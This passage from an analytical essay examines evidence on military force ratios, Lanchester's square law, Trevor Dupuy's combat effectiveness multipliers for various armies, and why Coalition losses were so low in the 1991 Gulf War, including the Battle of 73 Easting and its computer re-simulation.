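| 1 to 1.5 | 56% (71) | 36% (14) | 55% (150) | 49% (104) |
| 1.5 to 2 | 63% (38) | 25% (12) | 59% (123) | 61% (88) |
| 2 to 2.5 | 50% (16) | 50% (6) | 71% (56) | 62% (63) |
| 2.5 to 3 | 57% (7) | none | 83% (53) | 66% (38) |
| 3 or more | 71% (17) | 100% (3) | 74% (183) | 68% (106) |

(Yigit's first row includes battles between exactly equal forces.)

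These figures test one version of the three-to-one rule, the statement in a 2014 US Army manual that defenders have historically had a better than even chance against an attacker about three times as strong. In the twentieth-century engagements, attackers won more than half the time at odds of between 1 and 1.5 to one. In the Civil War, where the two armies had similar weapons, training and doctrine, attackers won about half the time at roughly two to one, though only six battles fall in that band. Attackers won nine of the 12 battles fought between 1600 and 1900 at odds of 2.5 to 3.5 to one. The test is not exact, because the manual refers to "equivalent strength", which might include weapons, whereas the institute counted people, but the figures do not support the manual's claim.

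The casualty version of the rule fits the data no better. In RAND's form of it, both sides lose the same fraction of their forces at odds of three to one, and Lawrence found only one battle in each of his two sets that came close to this. The rule has still mattered in policy. In the 1980s the political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on it in a long dispute with Joshua Epstein over the balance between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Liang and Zhong (2025), in *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule*, add chance to the square law and find that the rule holds only for some combinations of the two sides' effectiveness and tolerance of losses, which would mean that no single ratio works for all armies.

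Some of the attacks in the twentieth-century set were only probes. When the institute removed 102 such cases, the attackers' success rate rose at most ratios. At ratios between 2 and 2.5 to one, it rose from 71% to 80%.

### Why analysts disagree about force ratio

Willard called force ratio a poor predictor, and the US Army study of 601 battles that Christian cites found it inadequate. Yigit grouped most of the 660 battles in a US Army database by war and concluded that force ratio was a valid predictor. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because in Yigit's totals attackers won about half of their battles at even numbers and 68% at three to one or more. Attackers tended to win more often when they had a large numerical advantage, but predicting a single battle by picking the larger side would often be wrong.

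Grouping battles by war does show a stronger effect of numbers in some wars. For battles in which the attacker was at least as numerous as the defender, Yigit estimated that going from equal numbers to two to one multiplied the attacker's odds of winning by about 5.6 in the American Civil War, 2.4 in the Napoleonic Wars, 1.4 in the First World War and 1.3 in the Second. When a database mixes wars, differences in quality obscure this effect. American forces won all eight battles against Mexico in 1846 and 1847, attacking with fewer men in six of them. In the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, attackers won only 3 of the 14 battles in which they were more numerous, and 11 of the other 15.

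Yigit set aside cases like that war as outliers or biased examples. That is reasonable for measuring the effect of numbers between similar armies, but it is a poor way to find out whether quality can make up for numbers, because it removes the battles in which quality did. The institute's 116 engagements between the Western Allies and Germany in 1944, which it describes as a contest between forces of roughly equal competence, fit the same explanation. All five attacks at about even numbers or worse failed, about a fifth of those at between 1.15 and 1.9 to one failed, and none of the 42 at 2.7 to one or more failed.

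Yigit's conclusion is stronger than his statistics support. His p-values for the four wars measure how well the whole fitted curve matches the data, not whether force ratio has any effect. His strongest result, a rank correlation of 0.89, comes from only seven pooled win rates. His data are also not independent of the Dupuy Institute's. The institute says the Army built its database from Dupuy's research and introduced errors in doing so. The two sets of 49 Civil War battles have identical counts in every row of the table above.

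### An experiment with ants

An experimenter can avoid the problem of commanders choosing their battles by setting the numbers on each side. For *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (2023), Lymbery, Webber and Didham first staged fights between a few strong soldiers and many weak ones in the video game *Age of Empires II*. They then put a fixed number of large, strong Australian meat ants against increasing numbers of much smaller Argentine ants. Some arenas were open and others contained obstacles.

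Numbers mattered more on open ground in the game, and fewer meat ants died in cluttered arenas than in open ones. Lanchester's theory implies both results if obstacles limit how many enemies can reach one fighter at a time. Ants fight at close quarters, so the experiment is better evidence that obstacles reduce the advantage of numbers than of how much they would reduce it in a battle with guns.

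### The price of being outnumbered

The table converts the main results into the advantage that an outnumbered side would need. It also includes the work of M. Osipov, a Russian who tested his own equations against historical battles in 1915 and arrived at a power of 3/2.

| Evidence | k | Advantage needed at 2 to 1 | Advantage needed at 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iwo Jima, best fit | 2.05 | 4.1 | 112 |
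| Osipov's historical battles | 1.5 | 2.8 | 32 |
| Italy, using combat ratings | 1.47 | 2.8 | 29 |
| Ardennes, first ten days | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Battles of 1618–1905, using headcounts | about 0.5 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Italy, using headcounts | 0.41 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Kursk, logarithmic law | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two results from headcounts are probably too low, because they count the advantages small armies got from quality and position as effects of their size. The Kursk result comes from a law that fitted poorly, though better than two others. That leaves a range of roughly 1 to 2, with 1.5 as a reasonable middle value, close to the 1.6 in RAND's theatre models. None of the tests is good enough to narrow the range much, and the right figure probably varies with terrain and how well each side can see its targets.

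This uncertainty is tolerable at modest odds. A force with a fourfold advantage in quality can match an enemy twice its size if k is 2, about 2.5 times its size if k is 1.5, and four times its size if k is 1. At ten to one, the required advantage ranges from 10 to 100 over the same values of k, and there are few battles to check it against. The twentieth-century set has only 22 engagements at odds between 8 and 18 to one, and the attackers won all of them.

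## How large were the quality differences that Dupuy measured?

Lanchester's laws give the quality advantage that an outnumbered army needs. Trevor Dupuy estimated the advantage that real armies have had by calculating strength multipliers from battles. Most of his multipliers lie between 1.2, for German troops against the Americans and British in the Second World War, and 2.5, for Israeli troops against Syrians. On those figures, 100 of the better soldiers would match 120 to 250 enemy soldiers.

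### From weapon scores to a multiplier

Dupuy's Quantified Judgment Model compares the result that a battle should have had with the result it did have. The Dupuy Institute describes how the model predicts a result, and Hartley, Posen and colleagues (1991), in *Forecasting Relative Combat Effectiveness*, a study for the US Defense Department, give the equations. An analyst works through five steps:

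1. Give each type of weapon a lethality score based on its physical characteristics.
2. Adjust the scores for terrain, weather and control of the air, and add them up to get the strength of each force, S.
3. Multiply S by V, the factor for circumstances such as posture, fortifications and surprise. Dividing one side's S × V by the other's gives the predicted combat power ratio.
4. Score the actual result from each side's casualties, the ground it gained or held, and how far it accomplished its mission. This gives the actual combat power ratio.
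5. Divide the actual ratio by the predicted one. The answer is the combat effectiveness value, or CEV.

Dupuy (1997), in *Technology And The Human Factor In War*, works through the battle of Antietam, fought in 1862 in the American Civil War. George McClellan attacked with 89,000 Union soldiers, and Robert E. Lee defended with 39,000 Confederates. The Union had 2.28 times as many men, but Dupuy's allowance for Lee's defensive position cut its predicted advantage to 1.4 to 1. Seen from Lee's side, that is 0.71 to 1. Lee held the battlefield, and Dupuy scored the actual result as 1.16 to 1 in his favour:

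CEV = 1.16 / 0.71 = 1.63

The allowance for the position is also worth about 1.63 (2.28 divided by 1.4). So Dupuy explains half of Lee's success by a multiplier he chose beforehand and the other half by the CEV, which is the remainder. If the position was worth 2, the CEV falls to about 1.3.

Dupuy credited the whole 63% Confederate advantage to generalship, because he thought the soldiers on the two sides were equal. He rated Lee 10 and McClellan barely 6. For Chancellorsville he rated Lee 10 and Joseph Hooker 5, but for Gettysburg, two months later, he gave both Lee and George Meade 8. Because Lee's rating fell by a fifth in two months, it seems to describe the results of the battles more than it explains them.

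### Estimates by army

The table gives Dupuy's main estimates for twentieth-century armies. They come from his 1997 article and from *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986). For Egypt, the source is the Dupuy Institute's *Measuring Human Factors based upon Casualty Effectiveness*, which quotes his book on the Arab–Israeli wars.

| Better army and its opponent | CEV | Basis |
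|---|---|---|
| Germans against the Western Allies, 1943–45 | about 1.2 | Average of engagements from Salerno to the Ardennes |
| Israelis against Egyptians, 1967 | 1.75 | Average for the war |
| Israelis against Egyptians, 1973 | 1.98 | Average for the war |
| Israelis against Syrians, 1967 and 1973 | about 2.5 | Average for both wars |
| Germans against Soviets, Kursk, 1943 | 2.40 | Eight days of one German corps's offensive |
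| Germans against Russians, both world wars | 2 to 3 | General range |
| British against Argentines, Falklands, 1982 | 2.5 to 4 | Rough guess |

Dupuy said of the Falklands that he had not analysed the data in detail and that reliable figures were hard to get.

Kursk is Dupuy's clearest case of quality losing to numbers. The German corps attacked through very deep fortifications, against an enemy with more tanks and, for most of the offensive, slightly more control of the air. It inflicted heavy casualties and advanced for more than a week, until the Soviets sent in an army group from reserve. The Germans had no comparable reserves left. Over the whole war, Dupuy and colleagues say, the Soviets outnumbered the Germans by more than three to one, which was enough to overcome the German quality multiplier of 2 to 3.

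In the 1997 article, Dupuy set out to show that people matter at least as much as technology. He pointed to South African troops in Angola in 1987 and 1988, who operated effectively although the enemy controlled the air and, in one of three battles, had 20 medium tanks while the South Africans had none. He also cited Israel's chief of staff, Rafael Eytan, who said after Israel beat Syria in Lebanon in 1982 that the result would have been the same if the two armies had swapped weapons. In the handbook, Dupuy and colleagues attribute the German and Israeli advantage to more professional organisation and preparation for war, not to greater bravery or intelligence.

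### How much the figure varies from battle to battle

Individual battles can differ a lot from the average. Hartley and colleagues used Dupuy's model to calculate a CEV for each of 56 battles that Germany fought in the two world wars. A CEV below 1 means that Germany's opponents fought better.

| Germany's opponent | Battles | Mean German CEV | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1914–16 | 9 | 3.15 | 1.56 | 5.49 |
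| Britain, 1915 | 9 | 1.22 | 0.60 | 2.41 |
| United States, 1918 | 10 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| Soviet Union, 1941–44 | 9 | 2.85 | 1.56 | 4.35 |
| Britain, 1943–44 | 9 | 1.54 | – | – |
| United States, 1943–44 | 10 | 1.23 | 0.68 | 2.18 |

(The study's list for Britain in the Second World War repeats the Soviet figures by mistake, so only the mean is usable.)

The German advantage over Russia appears in all 18 battles, but its size is much less certain. The four Kursk engagements in the list range from 1.9 to 3.9, compared with the 2.4 in Dupuy's article.

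The Germans had a CEV below 1 in four of the ten battles against the Americans in 1943 and 1944. With results this scattered, the usual statistical calculation leaves the mean uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so these ten battles alone are compatible with no German advantage. A simple average of ratios also overstates the German advantage. CEVs of 2 in one battle and 0.5 in another should cancel out, but they average 1.25. A geometric mean avoids this problem and gives 1.16 for the ten battles against the Americans. For the nine against the British in 1915, it gives 1.09 instead of 1.22.

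The American figures for 1918 are the oddest because they conflict with the 1986 handbook, which gives the Germans an advantage of about 1.2 over the British, French and Americans in both world wars. In the 1918 figures, the Americans did better in all ten battles and were on average about twice as effective. Hartley and colleagues explain that the Germans were dispirited after their last great offensive failed, while the Americans were fresh and eager. That is plausible, but it means that a CEV describes two armies at one moment in a war and may not hold a few years later.

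No CEV in the list reaches 6, the highest value the model's rules normally allow. Hartley and colleagues thought it would be hard to find a historical case above 6.

### Casualties and the square law

Dupuy also compared armies by their casualty trade-off, the number of losses that 100 soldiers on one side inflict per day divided by the same figure for the other side. By his rule of thumb, the trade-off is usually about the square of the CEV.

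This is Lanchester's square law in another form, since the casualty trade-off is an attrition-rate advantage, uncorrected for circumstances, and the CEV is a strength multiplier. The agreement is notable because the 1986 handbook leaves out Lanchester's equations, on the grounds that they do not come from historical data and do not necessarily match it well.

In the eight-day German offensive at Kursk, every 100 Germans inflicted 5.15 casualties a day and every 100 Soviets inflicted 1.11, a trade-off of 4.64. The square of 2.40 is 5.76, so the rule's prediction is about a quarter too high, and a power of 1.75 would fit. For the Germans against the Western Allies, the trade-off was about 1.5, and the square of 1.2 is 1.44. This closer fit is weak evidence for the rule, because the numbers are so close to 1 that rounding alone would allow any power from about 1.7 to 3.

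Both cases are consistent with the upper part of the 1 to 2 range that other tests of Lanchester's laws suggest. They are weak evidence for it, though, because casualties are one of the three results from which Dupuy calculated the CEV.

The handbook gives what looks like a different rule, that an army's ability to inflict casualties is almost directly proportional to its CEV. Both rules can be true if the handbook means total losses. Suppose 100 Germans with a CEV of 2.4 fight 240 Soviets. Under the square law, each German inflicts losses 5.76 times as fast as each Soviet, but 2.4 times as many Soviets are shooting, so the Soviets lose 2.4 men for every German lost. The loss-exchange ratio equals the CEV only when numbers exactly offset quality, as they do here.

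Confusing the two measures can make an army sound much better than Dupuy thought it was. The Dupuy Institute's *Their Wehrmacht was Better than our Army* (2020) cites a 1985 *Washington Post* article that quoted him as saying German soldiers inflicted casualties on the British and Americans at "about a 50 percent higher rate" than they suffered them. On Dupuy's figures, the Allies needed 20% more men, not the 50% more that a reader might infer from the quotation.

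### A check without the model

Christopher Lawrence compared the same kinds of armies using only the force ratio and the ratio of losses in each group of attacks, without weapon scores or allowances for terrain. The first four columns below come from the Dupuy Institute's summary of his totals. The last column multiplies the better army's loss-exchange ratio by the ratio of enemy to friendly troops, which gives its attrition-rate advantage.

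| Attacks | Number | Attackers per defender | Attackers lost per defender lost | Better army's attrition-rate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviets attacking Germans, Kursk | 18 | 1.43 | 6.04 | 8.6 |
| Germans attacking Soviets, Kursk | 31 | 1.34 | 0.30 | 2.5 |
| Arab armies attacking Israelis, 1956–73 | 18 | 3.02 | 2.81 | 8.5 |
| Israelis attacking Arab armies, 1956–73 | 33 | 1.04 | 0.31 | 3.1 |

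In each pair, both armies attacked in some engagements and defended in others. If defending helps both armies equally, it raises the better army's advantage when that army defends and lowers it by the same factor when it attacks. Multiplying the two figures and taking the square root cancels the effect of defending, which leaves an attrition-rate advantage of 4.6 for the Germans and 5.1 for the Israelis.

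Under the square law, these become strength multipliers of 2.2 and 2.3. Both are 2.0 if only attacks at roughly even numbers are counted, although just two of the Arab attacks qualify. These figures are close to Dupuy's 2.4 for Kursk and his 1.75 to 2.5 for Israel. With a power of 1.5 instead of 2, the multipliers rise to 2.8 and 3.0.

The agreement suggests that Dupuy's results for these wars did not depend heavily on his weapon scores. Lawrence's figures still include some factors that Dupuy tried to remove, such as Israel's control of the air. They also used much of the same data, so an error in the records would affect both sets of results.

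Victories give another estimate. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios in the Arab-Israeli Wars (1956-1973)* lists the results of the same 51 engagements.

| Attackers per defender | Israeli attacks won | Arab attacks won |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 13 of 16 | 0 of 1 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 9 of 10 | 0 of 1 |
| 1.5 to 3 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| More than 4 | 0 of 1 | 5 of 7 |

The Arab armies needed about four attackers per defender to win, while the Israelis usually won when attacking with fewer men than the defender. If defence again helps both sides equally, the Arab break-even ratio is the value of defence times the Israeli multiplier, and the Israeli break-even ratio is the value of defence divided by that multiplier. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives the square of the multiplier. This is at least 4, so the multiplier is at least 2.

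The comparison is not entirely fair to the Arab armies. All but one of their attacks took place in 1973, whereas the Israeli attacks include those of 1967, when Israel had destroyed most of the Egyptian air force in a surprise attack. But the casualty and victory figures both point to a multiplier of about 2 or a little more.

### What else the multiplier may contain

The CEV includes the effects of mistakes about the circumstances and of anything the model leaves out, so the arithmetic can't show that it measures the soldiers' skill.

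In eight Civil War battles in the 1986 handbook, an average of about 50,200 Confederates inflicted 7,849 casualties, and 68,250 Union soldiers inflicted 7,529. Each Confederate therefore inflicted about 1.4 times as many casualties as each Union soldier, nearly the same as the trade-off of 1.5 for Germans against the Western Allies. Dupuy attributed the German figure to a better army, but he thought the Confederate and Union soldiers were equals. He may have been right both times, since he had adjusted for position in the German case and the Confederates often fought on the defensive. But the casualty figures alone can't justify treating the two cases differently.

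The allowance for position can even decide which army looks better. In nine battles of 1915, the handbook reports, an average of 18,133 Germans fought 13,628 British, and the Germans lost 1,034 men a day while the British lost 1,138. Dupuy and colleagues take this as a sign of German superiority, but the Germans had a third more men, and the average German inflicted losses at only 0.83 times the rate of the average British soldier. Hartley and colleagues list what appear to be the same nine battles, with the Germans attacking in all of them, and find a mean CEV of 1.22. This German advantage therefore depends on how much the model allows for the difficulty of attacking and how it scores the other results.

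Zetterling (1997), in *CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943*, thinks that the allowance for defensive positions may have hidden part of the German advantage in the Second World War. The model's developers seem to have set it by professional judgement, before they discovered that the Germans fought better. Because the Germans were usually defending, the developers could have mistaken some of the German quality for the value of the positions. If so, German CEVs should be higher in battles where the Germans attacked, and Zetterling found such a tendency in 20 engagements from September and October 1943. He regards the explanation as only a hypothesis until someone tests it on a larger set of engagements.

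The model also omits supply, because it counts guns but not the shells they fire. According to scattered figures that Zetterling collected, American 105 mm howitzers in Normandy fired about 41 rounds a day in July 1944, while a German study of the fighting in Russia put the usual rate for the same calibre at 13 to 22. German gunners would therefore look less effective than they were, because they had less ammunition. Lawrence (1997), in *Response To “CEV Calculations in Italy, 1943”*, accepted that the CEV includes logistics and that the Germans might score higher if a model treated supply separately.

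### The dispute over the Germans in Italy

Zetterling observes that Dupuy's model drew little objection when it rated the Germans above the Soviets or the Israelis above their enemies. The dispute was over its rating of the Germans above the Western Allies, which Brown (1986) challenged in *Colonel Trevor N. Dupuy and the Mythos of Wehrmacht Superiority*, published in *Military Affairs*. Zetterling and others later checked the Italian engagements that had produced much of the evidence against archival records, and found mistakes on both sides.

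Zetterling found that the database listed many heavy guns from corps and army reserve units for the Germans at Salerno, when almost none of those units were there. He thought it overstated German artillery by about 100%. An army that achieves the same result with half the guns must have fought better, so the correction raises the German CEV. Zetterling estimated a CEV of 1.4 to 1.5 for the Germans in Italy in 1943, rather than 1.2 to 1.3.

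Richard Anderson (1998), in *More on the QJM/TNDM Italian Battles*, checked the Allied figures as well. He counted about 440 American and British guns at Salerno where the database had 846, and about 175 medium tanks where it had 488. These corrections lower the German CEV, because they mean the Allies achieved the same results with far less equipment. For German guns, Anderson found a much smaller error than Zetterling had, about 342 against 394 in the database, though he thought one division's total was suspiciously high. The database also left out the Allied naval guns that helped decide the later stages of the battle, and counting them would raise the German CEV.

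The German casualty figures also needed correcting because German units, unlike British and American units, did not report lightly wounded men whom the division's own aid station treated and sent back to duty. Lawrence estimated that this made the German figures 17 to 20% too low. The effect on the German CEV is smaller because casualties are only part of it.

The scoring of missions is another problem. Zetterling's example is the US 36th Infantry Division's failed attempt to cross the Rapido River. The mission may have been impossible, in which case the score partly reflects the judgement of a higher headquarters. He suspected that the side losing a war gives its units more impossible missions. Lawrence agreed that the mission score was "very fuzzy" and that analysts had no systematic way to assign it, but he didn't want to calculate CEVs without it. His own tables of victories have the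 same problem. They list a 1956 engagement at Abu Ageila as an Israeli defeat, even though the Israelis advanced 15 kilometres, because their orders were to get much further.

The sample is also a problem. Dupuy and colleagues estimated that the Second World War contained 4,000 to 5,000 engagements between divisions. They had detailed casualty data on 200 of these, which they described as neither random nor representative. In Italy in the autumn of 1943, nearly all the German divisions were mechanised or parachute troops, so they may have been better than the average German division. Zetterling adds that many of the divisions in Italy were newly raised or had been rebuilt after heavy losses.

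Lawrence's main reply is that he still found a German advantage similar to Dupuy's after the corrections, although every number changed. In a comment under Richard Anderson's article, he explains that the institute revised the Italian engagements, including all of the British ones, and that he then compared casualties directly without using the model.

In one of the revisions, *More data on Port of Salerno engagements*, Lawrence (2026) replaces a single engagement with two. On the day of the landing, 12,917 British soldiers faced 2,995 Germans and lost 350 men to Germany's 70, which makes the casualty trade-off about 22 in Germany's favour. Over the next two days, with 16,837 British against 11,955 Germans, it was about 5.5. The German soldiers can't have become four times worse overnight, so the trade-off must partly reflect the situation, in which a small force defending a beach has few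 men to lose and many targets.

The errors don't all bias the estimates in the same direction, and none seems large enough to reverse the result in Italy. A German multiplier of 1.2 to 1.5 there is a reasonable estimate. The upper end is less likely, since Zetterling reached it without correcting for the overcount of Allied weapons or for the unreported German wounded. Errors of this size are too small to explain away Germany's advantage over the Soviet Union.

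### Can anyone predict a CEV?

A multiplier calculated from a battle's result is bound to fit that battle, so a better test is whether analysts can choose the multiplier first and then correctly predict the result.

Hartley and colleagues tried to predict it from the kind of society that an army came from. They compared the CEVs from their 56 battles with 33 national statistics from just before each war, such as steel output, school enrolment and infant mortality. Electricity production per person gave the closest match to the average CEVs. With Germany set to 1 on both measures, their equation was

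CEV = 0.19 + 0.75 × electricity production per person

The equation accounted for 92% of the variation in the averages. When applied to figures from the early 1980s, it and two similar equations gave American troops an advantage of 1.5 to 2.1 over Soviet troops.

The idea is plausible, because education and technical skill help both industry and armies, but the evidence for it is thin. The equation rests on eight data points, two of which compare Germany with itself. Pigs per person correlated with the CEV at 0.80, slightly better than steel production did. The choice of statistic also greatly affects the forecast. The Soviet Union by then made nearly twice as much steel per person as the United States, so an equation using steel would have rated Soviet troops higher.

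The equation also gets the most disputed case, Germans against Americans, the wrong way round. Based on electricity production in 1938, it implies that the Germans were only 0.8 times as effective as the Americans, but data from the battles of 1943 and 1944 gave 1.23. Hartley and colleagues presented the work as a feasibility study and asked for more data.

Tests of Dupuy's model on new battles are also hard to interpret, because Lawrence sometimes changed the CEV after a wrong prediction and ran the battle again. In 1997 he tested the model's successor, the Tactical Numerical Deterministic Model, on small battles between battalions. The Dupuy Institute lists 12 problem cases from the First World War and eight from the Second, including a raid on Makin in the Pacific, where the model predicted a win for the defenders but the US Marines won. The institute reports that for one German night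 attack, Lawrence gave the attackers a multiplier of 1.9 on the second run.

That is a sensible way to estimate the attackers' quality, but it no longer tests the model. A stricter test would take the CEV from earlier battles between the same armies. The battles around Belleau Wood in 1918 suggest that this would work only roughly. According to the Dupuy Institute, the US Marines usually needed a higher CEV than the Germans for the model to reproduce the results there, but the value was not very consistent.

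The best evidence that the method can predict anything comes from forecasts made before the fighting in the 1991 war against Iraq. Planners at the US Third Army greatly overestimated how long the war would last and how many casualties it would cause. *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, a US Army study by Aaron Anderson, found that forecasts based on Dupuy's historical methods were far more accurate. This was a single, unusually one-sided war, but nobody could have adjusted the multiplier to fit the result.

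## Why did the Coalition lose so few soldiers in 1991?

All the published forecasts of the 1991 war greatly overestimated Coalition casualties. Iraq had invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The following January, a Coalition led by the United States began to drive Iraqi forces out, with six weeks of bombing and then a ground war of about 100 hours. Biddle (1996) reports in *Victory Misunderstood* that the Coalition had 795,000 troops and lost 240 dead. The best forecast was three times too high, the next best was six times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

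Fewer than one in 3,000 of the Coalition's 795,000 soldiers died. Biddle puts that rate at under a tenth of Israel's in 1967 and under a twentieth of Germany's when it invaded Poland and France. Many of the soldiers never came near the enemy, but the rate was about the same in VII Corps, the American-led force that did the heaviest ground fighting. It had about 143,000 soldiers (Bourque, 1997, *Correcting Myths about the Persian Gulf War*), of whom 47 died.

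The Coalition was not outnumbered in the theatre as a whole. Estimates of Iraqi strength on the eve of the ground war range from 183,000 to 547,000, and a detailed study for the US Air Force put it at 200,000 to 220,000. By that study's figures, the Coalition had nearly four times as many people, though its total included air and naval personnel. VII Corps alone had 1,487 tanks, while the two Iraqi divisions that blocked its way on 26 February had 465 between them at full strength.

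The Coalition had six months to prepare without interference. *Lessons of the Gulf War* (Rochlin and Demchak, 1991) describes how the US Army stripped its units in Germany and at home of spare parts and specialists. The M1 tank was reportedly ready for action 90% of the time, although in 1988 the Army had said it was struggling to train enough people to maintain its tanks in Europe. Because the Coalition was superior in both quantity and quality, Rochlin and Demchak thought the war did little to settle the dispute over quantity versus quality. The better evidence comes from a few local fights in which the Americans had no advantage in numbers.

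### The Battle of 73 Easting

The best documented of these fights was the Battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map. On the afternoon of 26 February, the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was scouting ahead of VII Corps in a sandstorm when it met the Tawakalna Division of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force. Three of the regiment's troops (units of 20 to 30 armoured vehicles) attacked with a total of 68 vehicles. Eagle Troop, in the lead, had 9 M1A1 tanks and 12 Bradleys, which are lightly armoured fighting vehicles. By Biddle's account, Eagle Troop destroyed 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes.

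The Iraqis counterattacked after dark and failed. In all, the three troops destroyed 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew, and the Americans apparently destroyed another of their own vehicles by mistake.

Other accounts differ. In The Strategy Bridge's *Eagle Troop at the Battle of 73 Easting*, H. R. McMaster, who commanded Eagle Troop, gives the time as 23 minutes and the number of T-72s as about 50. Biddle says the Americans destroyed a whole brigade, whereas Bourque describes the main target as one reinforced battalion of about 530 men, with six or seven more battalions still waiting. If the 113 destroyed vehicles were the entire opposing force, the Americans were outnumbered by about 1.7 to one.

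The square law can turn this result into a strength multiplier. Since bB² − rR² stays constant, the American attrition-rate advantage is

b/r = (R₀² − R₁²) / (B₀² − B₁²)

where 0 marks the numbers at the start and 1 the numbers at the end. With 113 Iraqi vehicles reduced to none and 68 American vehicles reduced to 67, the advantage is about 95 and the strength multiplier is about 10. The figure is fragile, because one more American loss to Iraqi fire would have cut the multiplier to 7, but even 7 is above the normal limit of 6 in Dupuy's model.

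### Explanations that rely on one cause

Bombing alone does not seem to explain the Coalition's low losses, although many people credited air power. It destroyed about 48% of the Iraqi tanks in the theatre but less than 24% of the Republican Guard's. About 2,000 tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived, and Biddle estimates that at least 600 of each fought back against VII Corps. In 1967, 2,250 Arab tanks had destroyed about 300 Israeli ones. At that rate, 1,200 Iraqi vehicles would have destroyed 160 Coalition vehicles, but the Iraqis destroyed only about 40.

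That leaves a factor of four to explain, or about 14 if all 4,100 surviving vehicles fought. A factor of four is not huge, given how much Dupuy's multipliers varied between battles. If the factor is four, bombing and mass surrender could explain much of the difference from 1967, and Biddle does not entirely rule out that several ordinary causes together explain the rest.

American tanks were also much better than Iraqi ones, but that alone probably doesn't explain the low losses. The M1A1 had a powerful stabilised gun, advanced armour and thermal sights, which detect heat and so work in darkness and dust. The US Marines mostly used M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, which had none of these, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did, in total and as a share of their strength. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, a resident opposing force with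 simulated T-72s had almost always beaten units with M1A1s.

The training battles are good evidence that the tank alone does not guarantee victory with few losses. The Marine comparison is less convincing than it first appears, because the Marine Corps estimated that most of the Iraqi armoured vehicles destroyed on its front were empty at the time, and so could not fire back at the Marines' older tanks.

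A third explanation is the "left hook", in which two corps drove around the western end of the Iraqi line. But Guard units had turned to face west by the time VII Corps reached them, so the main battles were frontal attacks on prepared positions. The Marines attacked head-on too. The manoeuvre may still have helped by leaving the Iraqis less time to dig in. The Tawakalna Division had been in its new positions for only a day or two, and Bourque lists lack of time as one possible reason its defences were half-built. Biddle replies that Iraqi engineers had started work there about two weeks earlier, and that a Western unit would have begun digging within hours of arriving.

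Numbers explain little of the Coalition's low losses in fights where the two sides were about equal in size. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Republican Guard brigade of roughly the same size that was defending a front of less than 10 kilometres. In 40 minutes, the Americans destroyed the Guard brigade's armour and killed 340 Iraqis without suffering any casualties.

The remaining possible explanations are morale and skill. Conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers, but the Republican Guard did not. Some of its infantry hid until American vehicles had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind. Biddle agrees that the Iraqis were much less skilled, but points out that the British against the Italians in 1941, the Israelis in 1967 and the Royal Marines against Argentine conscripts in 1982 had similar advantages and still lost soldiers at ten or more times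 the Coalition's rate. If skill alone produced the result of 1991, the gap must have been far wider than in any of those wars. Nobody had measured the gap, so Biddle's argument rests on plausibility, and it did not persuade everyone. Dupuy contrasted the believers in technology with those who thought better training, skill and dedication were the main reason for the Coalition's margin.

### How better weapons made mistakes more costly

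Biddle argues that the Coalition lost so few soldiers because skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Advanced weapons let a skilled attacker exploit mistakes that would have done a defender much less harm in earlier wars.

Biddle's clearest example of Iraqi error is the way the Republican Guard prepared its positions. Western armies dig tanks into the ground and hide the excavated soil. The Guard left its vehicles on the surface and piled loose sand around them. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away and gave no protection. American crews saw their shells pass through the sand and the vehicle behind it and out into the desert. A properly dug-in tank would have been invisible to thermal sights at long range and safe from the same gun.

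Surprise and air power combined in a similar way. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles and run for shelters when they heard explosions. Their outposts failed to warn the main line that tanks were coming, so many crews mistook the first shots for another air raid. In one troop's sector, 18 minutes passed between first contact with the main Iraqi line and the first observed return fire. The bombing therefore made American tanks more effective even where it had destroyed few Iraqi tanks.

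The attackers still had to be good enough to exploit these openings. The regiment kept a tight formation through a sandstorm in unfamiliar territory, and 182 of its 215 shots (85%) hit their targets.

McMaster also attributes the result to both skill and technology, and his account supports the claim about surprise. The Iraqi commander told the Americans that he had not known he was under attack until a soldier ran into his bunker shouting about tanks. The account fits less well with the claim about positions, because McMaster calls the defence "fundamentally sound". It included minefields, and the tanks were behind a slight rise, where they could ambush anyone who crossed it. When McMaster's own tank crossed the rise, he saw eight T-72s at close range with the naked eye, so at least at that moment, surprise probably mattered more than the range of the thermal sights.

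### The battle fought again on a computer

Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where Biddle worked, helped build a minute-by-minute record of the battle from surveys of the ground and interviews with participants. They ran it through Janus, an Army combat simulation that tracks individual vehicles. When the simulation included the real technology and both Iraqi mistakes (poor positions and no warning), the Americans lost an average of 2 vehicles and the Iraqis 86. These losses were close to the real ones, so Biddle could change one condition at a time and compare the results.

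| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | US vehicles lost, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 2 |
| Poor positions only | Thermal sights and air supremacy | about 2 |
| No warning only | Thermal sights and air supremacy | 5 |
| Neither | Thermal sights and air supremacy | almost 50 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Air supremacy only | 16 |
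| Poor positions only | Air supremacy only | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Neither | 40 |
| Poor positions and no warning | Thermal sights and air supremacy, but a strung-out advance | more than 25 |

When the Iraqis corrected both mistakes, they lost about 30 vehicles instead of 86, and the Americans lost 50 instead of 2. The loss-exchange ratio, meaning Iraqi vehicles lost per American vehicle lost, therefore fell from 43 to about 0.6, although neither side's equipment had changed.

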